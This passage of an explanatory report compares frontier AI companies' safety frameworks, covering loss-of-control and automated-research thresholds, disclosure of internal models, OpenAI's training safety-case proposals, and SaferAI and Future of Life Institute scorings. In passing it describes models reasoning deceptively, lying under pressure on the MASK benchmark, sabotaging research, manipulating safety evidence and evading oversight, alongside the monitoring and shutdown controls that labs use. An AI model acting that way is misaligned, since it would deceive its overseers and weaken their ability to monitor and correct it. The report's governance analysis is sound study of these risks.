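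Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction, from treating loss of control as a separate research topic towards including it in its main thresholds. Earlier versions of its framework included exploratory warning levels for models that begin to reason deceptively. Version 3.0, from September 2025, added procedures for misalignment to the thresholds for AI research, on the grounds that a model capable of this research will probably be working inside the company's own development process. The company also extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of such models, which goes further than its rules on misuse, though it still has to decide what counts as large-scale. When a model sets off an alert, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

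Meta's 2025 framework covered catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, but had no loss-of-control scenario. Meta added loss of control when it rewrote the framework in 2026, with a section on how models behave when they have more autonomy and whether the controls on that behaviour work.

xAI chose a number. Under its August 2025 framework, a model was acceptable for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and counts how often it contradicts its own belief. Outsiders can check the result, which is a real advantage, but the limit is very loose, far looser than xAI's limit on answering restricted questions. A model could lie in 49 of every 100 such cases and pass. Honesty in short conversations is also only indirect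 evidence about what a model would do with access to a company's computers.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research matters for loss of control because AI could improve faster than people can check it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI's ability to automate this research.

| Threshold | What would reach it | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
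| OpenAI, High | A model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply High-level security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
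| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly owes much to automation | Carry out security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Review a safety case before external release or large-scale internal use |
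| Google DeepMind, automation (2025) | A model that could fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at a similar cost | Review a safety case before external release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI lists only security controls as safeguards for High in this category. These could stop a thief from taking the model, but would do less to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the research it helps with. But the framework also says that by the time a model reaches High, OpenAI should have made significant progress on the larger investments in safety research and security that Critical will require.

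One of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold could give a late warning. It measures how quickly models improve, and OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If OpenAI relied on this test and waited three months to be sure the pace would last, it could have built three new generations of models before it stopped. The other test, a superhuman research agent, should give an earlier warning, as long as OpenAI recognises such an agent when it has one.

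Anthropic recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry at this threshold than the one in its own plan. It says a developer should show that even its most privileged staff, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, deliberately or not. AI might by then be doing much of the research behind these arguments, so developers should also consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard, though it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

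### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" as achieving in one year what would normally take two. This is a larger change than it may seem, because progress in AI compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, a developer normally increases its computing power 3-fold in a year and also makes its methods 3 times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 9 times as much computing power:

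3 × 3 = 9

In a second year at that pace, the developer would multiply the result by 9 again:

9 × 9 = 81

Double the rate of progress therefore means about 81-fold effective growth in one year. Going from 9-fold to 18-fold growth would raise the rate to only about 1.3 times normal, because 9<sup>1.3</sup> is roughly 18. On the same illustrative numbers, the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold would mean 9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59,000-fold, growth in a year.

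Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast the overall capabilities of AI grow. These capabilities have no natural unit, so the company has to estimate the pace indirectly, from test results and other signs. It must then compare that estimate with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. As AI does more of the research, examples of progress without much AI help get older and less relevant as a baseline.

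Showing that AI caused the change is harder still. Suppose a company achieved 81-fold growth because it bought 27 times as much computing power while its methods became 3 times as efficient, which is the usual gain. Progress would have doubled because of the extra spending, not AI. If both factors had instead grown 9-fold, AI might explain the larger gain in efficiency, but so might a larger staff or the extra experiments that more computing power allows. The company can't rerun the year without AI to find out.

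Asking researchers how much faster they work does not solve the problem because, as Anthropic points out, doubling their productivity does not necessarily double progress. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish. Anthropic's definition allows for some of this uncertainty, since it requires only that automation *plausibly* account for a substantial part of the doubling.

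Anthropic had to apply the definition in 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a large acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had occurred in the past. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, a judgment based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

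Using forecasts makes sense because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But relying on forecasts also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

Even the estimates of past progress were close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. No existing measure of AI progress is likely to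 be accurate enough to distinguish the two.

The November decision also exposes a gap in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Several of its rules, including Anthropic's two promises about competitors, apply only if a particular *model* crosses this threshold, but the company can now meet the threshold because of its overall pace. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a model that clearly triggers those rules.

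### What companies disclose about internal models

A model can be in heavy use inside a company for months before the public hears of it. Anthropic has the most specific rules on such internal use. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular Risk Reports must cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports also review whether decisions to start using high-risk internal models between reports still seem reasonable.

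The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when staff begin using the model, so a slow assessment would delay disclosure. The August Risk Report includes notes on unreleased models, a description of the review before internal use, and an appendix on how Anthropic monitors that use. One of the models it focuses on is identified only as "Model 2".

OpenAI says its legal framework covers the models it has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. The company has also disclosed specific problems, including the failures of its long-running model in July. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. These disclosures are useful, but they mostly concern problems that have already happened.

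OpenAI's November account of its precautions was more specific. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models without internet access, automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An auditor with access could check the 35-second figure, but describing its current practice does not commit OpenAI to maintaining it.

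California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. State law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so officials may know much more than the public does.

Internal use also limits what a pause achieves. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its precautions could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being willing or obliged to withhold it at signs of trouble. Withholding a model from customers reduces misuse, but the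 model can still work on AI research unless the company also restricts its own staff's use of it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI addressed the period before release more directly in September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case for the training run.

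The documentation would cover how the company tries to prevent misalignment, how it contains the model, and how it would detect problems. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese summary by 卜, a colleague from outside the training team would write a dissent report with any flaws they find in the argument and a separate estimate of the risk, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

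OpenAI's guidelines also call for pauses during training. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run would stop automatically. The company would need a plan for pausing all relevant runs if it discovered something that undermined the safety case, such as a new security flaw. In their performance reviews, the leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and any incidents.

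After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that staff should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Otherwise, the model could keep influencing its successors after the company stopped using it.

These rules would be stronger than the Preparedness Framework in two respects. They would apply to training below the Critical level, and they would let individual leaders block a run, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. However, everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI. Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case but would not be able to block a run.

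OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice in September, but presented them as early guidelines that it expected to change. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's current framework does not include the guidelines, so the company could skip a dissent report without breaking any commitment in it.

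Some critics doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that blocking only dangerous deployments may come too late and does nothing to prevent the theft of research that others could use to build a dangerous model. OpenAI's guidelines partly address these objections because they apply during training and cover the security of its research systems.

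Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue, so they could approve dangerous models. Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on such judgements, such as a ban on using any AI model for AI research until six months after its creation. That rule would be much easier to check, but it would hold back safe models as well as dangerous ones.

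OpenAI has since proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. A common measure would make companies' progress easier to compare, although it would not show how much of that progress was due to AI. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

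## Scoring the documents against risk-management standards

Frameworks differ so much in structure and vocabulary that readers may struggle to tell which company has promised more. One solution is to list what a good framework should contain and score every company against the list. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, has done this in unusual detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks in METR's count against 65 criteria. For each score, they quote the relevant passage, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

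SaferAI had rated companies before, using a system introduced in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. It graded them out of 5, and none scored above 4, the level for "strong" risk management. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a later set of ratings, from July 2025, that already used 65 criteria. SaferAI's first ratings drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards, but the newer study covers only frameworks. SaferAI explained that a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once, and that counting everything would favor companies that publish a lot.

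The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and colleagues, who adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions. For *risk identification*, a company earns marks by covering known dangers, looking for unknown ones, and working out how each could lead to harm. *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would notice that a model exceeds that level. *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards and the checks on whether they keep working, and *risk governance* covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

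### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, usually a test of what it can do. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Each indicator has a threshold, and together the thresholds make an if-then commitment. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. The company's risk tolerance determines how demanding the control threshold has to be.

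To use invented figures, suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophic biological attack. Its key risk indicator is a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model, and the threshold is a doubling of their success rate. The company estimates that a model past this threshold would, without safeguards, create a 5% chance of such an attack each year. The safeguards must then cut the risk by a factor of 50:

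5% ÷ 0.1% = 50

If the risk falls in proportion to the share of dangerous requests that get through, the safeguards can let through at most 1 in 50, or 2%, which is the threshold for the key control indicator. A careful company would set it lower, perhaps at 1%, in case its estimates were wrong. An outsider might think the 5% estimate is too low or that 0.1% is far too much risk to accept, but would at least know which numbers to dispute.

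None of the twelve frameworks contains a chain of reasoning like this. Google DeepMind came closest to justifying its pairs of thresholds, scoring 50% on that criterion because it gave reasons for matching particular levels of security to particular capabilities. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what its safeguards against misuse must achieve, but no company scored above 10% for putting this into numbers. Anthropic scored 10% for a numerical security threshold because it expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees on security and related work, which measures effort but gives little indication of whether a thief would succeed.

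### How the marks become a score

The assessors used seven possible marks: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may".

Anthropic's risk tolerance shows how the marks add up. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without defining them, although its capability thresholds gave some idea of what it had in mind. The assessors gave Anthropic 25% for a tolerance expressed in words, 0% for one that attaches probabilities to scenarios, and 0% for a fully numerical one. They then combined these marks with others in four steps:

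| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a tolerance | Average of 25%, 0% and 0% | 8% |
| Setting a tolerance | 80% weight on the 8% above; 20% weight on the process for choosing a tolerance, which scored 0% | 7% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 35% weight on the 7% above; 65% weight on putting the tolerance into practice, which scored 29% | 21% |
| Overall score | Average of the four dimensions: 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% | 34% |

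The first criterion therefore carries only about 2.3% of the total weight (⅓ × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25). Meta scored 75% on it for describing specific catastrophes it wanted to prevent. If Anthropic had scored the same, its overall score would have risen by just over one percentage point. Because the weight is so small, a company gains little by adding one good paragraph, and it can do very badly on something important and still rank first.

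### The results

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any dimension. These are the scores that Stelling and colleagues give:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
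| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
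| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of every company combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that adopted the best text any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median (bottom row). For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that the study treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Amazon had the most detailed security measures, for example, and Naver committed to testing its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold.

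A leading developer might not find it easy to copy these promises. According to the study, a company with weaker models faces less pressure to carry out what it writes, so it can more easily make ambitious promises.

The gap between the median and the best combined score is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them without inventing anything. Google DeepMind probably scores 12% on governance because its framework gives little or no defined role to the auditors and board committees that its parent company is large enough to have already. The gap is narrowest for analysis and evaluation, where the best combined score is only 39%. Companies may need methods in this area that nobody has developed yet.

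Small differences in the overall scores mean little. Anthropic finishes ahead of OpenAI only because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. The study also discloses that SaferAI, which did the scoring, helped write G42's framework. A company that gets such help should be expected to score well, though this doesn't make the score wrong.

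### The weakest areas

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%. Amazon scored 10% for saying that expert testers were critical in surfacing "early insights" into emerging capabilities. Most of the other frameworks list a few dangers and describe tests for them. A company that follows such a framework perfectly could still miss a new kind of failure, like the ones OpenAI discovered when its staff began using a model trained for long tasks.

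Every company scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance. Some describe the harm they want to prevent quite precisely. xAI's framework, for example, refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But none says what probability of such harm it would accept, so two companies could promise to prevent the same disaster while accepting very different odds of it. None committed to consulting the public about its risk tolerance.

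The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. The study calls these *assurance processes*, ways to show that a model won't cause harm even though it could. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, because it listed properties that would make a model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Google DeepMind mostly described research in progress. Anthropic promised to develop an argument that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but didn't explain how it would do so.

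Independent oversight was also rare. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive responsible for risk, and the study found it unclear whether this person was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for oversight by a board committee, and no other company scored above 25%. G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to outside reviews of their compliance, but Anthropic's covered only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

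### Problems with the method

The study measures what companies have written, which may differ a lot from what they do. xAI scored 58% for its risk culture and OpenAI only 20%, but xAI earned part of its credit for a sentence saying that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies with good practices and short documents, and overrate those with detailed promises and poor follow-through. They reply that companies should put their practices in public documents, and that a low score means a framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good defence of the scores as a judgement on the documents, but it doesn't justify treating the table as a ranking of how safe the companies are.

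The scoring may also penalise honesty. A company that writes "we may" because it doesn't yet know what will work gets a lower mark than one that writes "we will" and doesn't follow through. The fines in California's SB 53 strengthen the incentive to be vague. The authors acknowledge that detailed commitments may create legal liability, but see this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. They also accept alternatives to detail in some places. For example, if a company has a strong outside process for verifying its security, the mark for that process can replace a lower mark for the company's own description and evidence.

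Detail doesn't guarantee quality either. A company could earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold precisely and still set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The study can't detect this, because judging whether a threshold or safeguard works requires test data and internal documents.

The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The team then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent, but agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than two people reaching the same scores separately.

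Two findings look doubtful. The study says no company set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, and gave xAI 0% for this. But xAI's 1-in-20 limit on answering restricted questions sounds very much like one. The assessors may have counted it as a measure of risk instead, though they gave xAI only 10% for those. They also praise Google DeepMind in the appendix for naming several governance bodies, but mark it down in the main text because version 3.0 no longer names them. Neither problem would change the overall scores much, and readers can find them only because SaferAI published its reasoning.

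The weights are debatable too. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the total, while a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%. Someone who thinks halting development is the most important promise a company can make would reverse the two weights.

A more basic objection is that the study holds a young industry to the standards of much older ones. SaferAI calls its standard "aspirational" and says that low scores may be natural at this stage. The 54% figure answers the objection better because it shows how far companies could improve just by copying each other. That answer is weaker for risk tolerance, where there is little to copy. Aviation regulators can check their estimates against a long record of accidents, but no similar record exists for pandemics caused with AI. A company that announced a 0.1% tolerance might therefore be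 unable to tell reliably whether it was meeting it.

SaferAI argues that companies should state a tolerance anyway, because they already accept some level of risk when they choose their safeguards. Stating the level would let outsiders examine it and notice if the company later raised it. The argument is persuasive even if the estimates are rough, as long as the company is open about how rough they are.

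It is also unclear how much safer a company with a better framework would be. The study suggests that catching up with the best practices could make a substantial difference, which assumes that better frameworks reduce risk. That is plausible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world is still limited.

How bad the results are depends partly on what frameworks are for. Flexible wording may be sensible if a framework mainly helps a company learn how to manage new risks, since the company will need to change its plans. But the same wording makes it hard for regulators and the public to tell whether the company has broken a promise, which is a problem if they are supposed to use the framework to hold it to account. The study concludes that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn,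 but SB 53 relies on them for accountability.

### What has changed since the scoring

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that SaferAI scored. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the new version as a substantial update.

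Anthropic's new policy dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The old text scored 50% for its policy on halting development. If the new one scored 0% and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 1.6 points, putting it just behind OpenAI. But the new policy also added Risk Reports and rules for external review, which could raise its score on other criteria. SaferAI does not appear to have rescored any of the 2026 texts, so the 34% score applies to Anthropic's old policy, not its current one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that updated frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

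### Other ways of marking a framework

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading frameworks before SaferAI did. It sets out seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and grades from A to F. The criteria fall into three groups that roughly match the aims of the Seoul commitments: managing risks effectively, being accountable, and being transparent to outsiders.

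The rubric requires broader judgements than SaferAI's checklist. One criterion concerns the evidence behind a company's main choices, such as its thresholds, tests and safeguards. An assessor using the rubric could give a poor grade to a detailed framework whose thresholds made no sense, which would be hard to do with SaferAI's method. But assessors could more easily disagree about a broad quality such as "robustness" than about whether a company says how often it will test its models. Alaga and colleagues did not grade any companies, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's.

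In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The practices probably came from the university's own guidance for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release.

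These findings broadly match SaferAI's, which also showed weak risk analysis and little monitoring for new dangers after release. But eWeek reports no scores or ranking from Berkeley, so it is unclear whether the two assessments put the companies in the same order.

Other ratings only partly agree with SaferAI's. The Future of Life Institute's index, which covers much more than frameworks, also puts Anthropic and OpenAI first, but it places Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI has Meta narrowly ahead. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their narrow focus on written commitments. Meta's 2025 framework described particular disasters and how the company would watch for new ones, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary language. The other two ratings also cover areas that SaferAI's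 leaves out, such as safety research.

Even where the ratings agree, they may not be fully independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) has a heading identical to one of SaferAI's, "Classification of Applicable Known Risks".

The percentages are even harder to compare than the rankings. *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier rapid review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Amazon 58%, more than three times its score from SaferAI. Both assessments praised Amazon's security measures. The two teams scored different documents against different lists, and a company's percentage depends heavily on how demanding the list is.

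## Grades and syntheses by expert panels

SaferAI calculates its percentages by comparing the text of each framework with a checklist. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks and relies more on judgement. The institute gives a panel of experts evidence on each company's documents and conduct, and the experts assign letter grades. Governments have taken another approach with the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts help summarise research on AI risks without grading any company.

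### How the institute makes the Index

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute looked for companies with the most capable models, judging partly by a public leaderboard in April, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten.

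The institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators, each concerning one practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws or how well its model does on a safety benchmark. The indicators cover risk assessment (six), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). "Existential safety" means being prepared for the extreme risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

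Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports. The institute also sent each company a survey on 20 April, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. For the frameworks domain, it used SaferAI's four dimensions as indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own panel assigned the grades. SaferAI has also kept publishing its own ratings online, which the Index lists as last updated in July 2026, so they may be more current than SaferAI's 2025 study.

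Six of the seven reviewers were academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The seventh was Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains they had expertise in, and the institute set no weights for the indicators. One reviewer could therefore base a grade for frameworks mainly on the thresholds, and another mainly on who makes the decisions.

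The grading sheets describe what each letter means, to keep the reviewers roughly consistent. A framework gets a B if it is robust and defines thresholds and oversight, with only minor gaps. A basic framework without clear thresholds or details of governance gets a C, and a company with no credible framework gets an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, so frameworks make up one-sixth of the total.

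### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute published two versions of its grading scale. The simplified version on its web page gives 4 points for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C, 1 for a D and 0 for an F. The full report adds plus and minus grades, such as 4.3 for an A+, 3.7 for an A- and 3.3 for a B+. The overall grades fit this finer scale if each number is the minimum for its grade. For example, Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66, just below the 2.7 at which a B- would normally start.

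| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

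The Future of Life Institute's publications are inconsistent about two of these results. According to its web page, no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the table in its two-page summary has D+ as the highest grade. The full report contains both the C- statement and the table, and its separate breakdown of the domain also gives D+, so D+ is the right figure. The C- statement is technically true, but it makes the leaders sound slightly better than they were. The full report also gives OpenAI an overall C+ in one passage and a C in its tables. The C fits OpenAI's score, because a C+ would start at 2.3.

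Several companies' overall scores were very close to a grade boundary. If the panel had raised Anthropic's average for frameworks by 0.3, the company's overall score would have risen by 0.05, enough for a B-. xAI was 0.05 short of a D-. Larger gaps between companies, such as Google DeepMind's 0.69 lead over Meta, are more informative than small ones, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

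### What the reviewers criticised

Five of the nine companies had frameworks for the panel to assess. The reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed and credited it for making a named executive responsible and allowing external reviews. They liked that Google DeepMind matched its security measures to RAND's levels. They praised Meta for working out how attackers might use its models but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little credit for having safety teams and for signing a set of Chinese industry commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic.

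The panel mainly criticized the thresholds for rarely including numbers, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI did set numerical limits for releasing a model, but it still got a D because its framework did not say who had the authority to enforce them.

The reviewers found similar problems at larger companies. They said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement, and that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. That would give the group a veto, but it might change less than the reviewers hoped, because OpenAI's leadership also appoints its members.

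They also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks throughout the industry.

In the domain on risk assessment, the institute also criticized the companies because none had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first biological thresholds depend on this kind of help, so without a trial the companies have to rely on less direct tests.

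The grades for existential safety were much lower. The panel found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for keeping highly advanced AI under control. These three scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba Cloud had four, and the remaining four companies had none. Meta got an F even though the reviewers welcomed its new interest in extreme risks.

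The standard for an A in this domain is very high. It requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and the institute found no public company plan that quantified the risk of losing control. When the previous edition came out in December 2025, a critic quoted in The Independent wanted proof that companies could reduce this risk to one in a hundred million per year, as for nuclear reactors. Nobody has a method that could support such a precise claim about a future AI system. The low grades therefore partly reflect the state of the science, though that is hardly reassuring about the companies building these systems.

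One reviewer also argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Finding a dangerous goal inside a model doesn't remove the goal, but detection can prevent harm if the company acts on it, for example by blocking a harmful action before the model completes it. How much protection detection offers depends on whether the company would notice in time and be willing to stop.

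### The companies' replies

Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index penalises open-source work, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The company argued that businesses that download its models decide how to adapt and deploy them, and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said it was risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. In eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without a response.

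Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the weights. But a company that releases open models can still publish a framework or answer a survey. Open developers also get some credit in the Index, because downloadable weights count as a form of access for outside safety researchers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release their weights too, and both ranked above xAI.

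Open developers can do well on other scorecards. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, measures how much companies disclose. The five open-weight developers it covers scored higher than the eight closed ones overall and in every domain. Mistral nevertheless earned no points for basic information about its model, such as its size. Transparency is not the same as safety, but these results suggest that Mistral's low grade has causes besides its open models.

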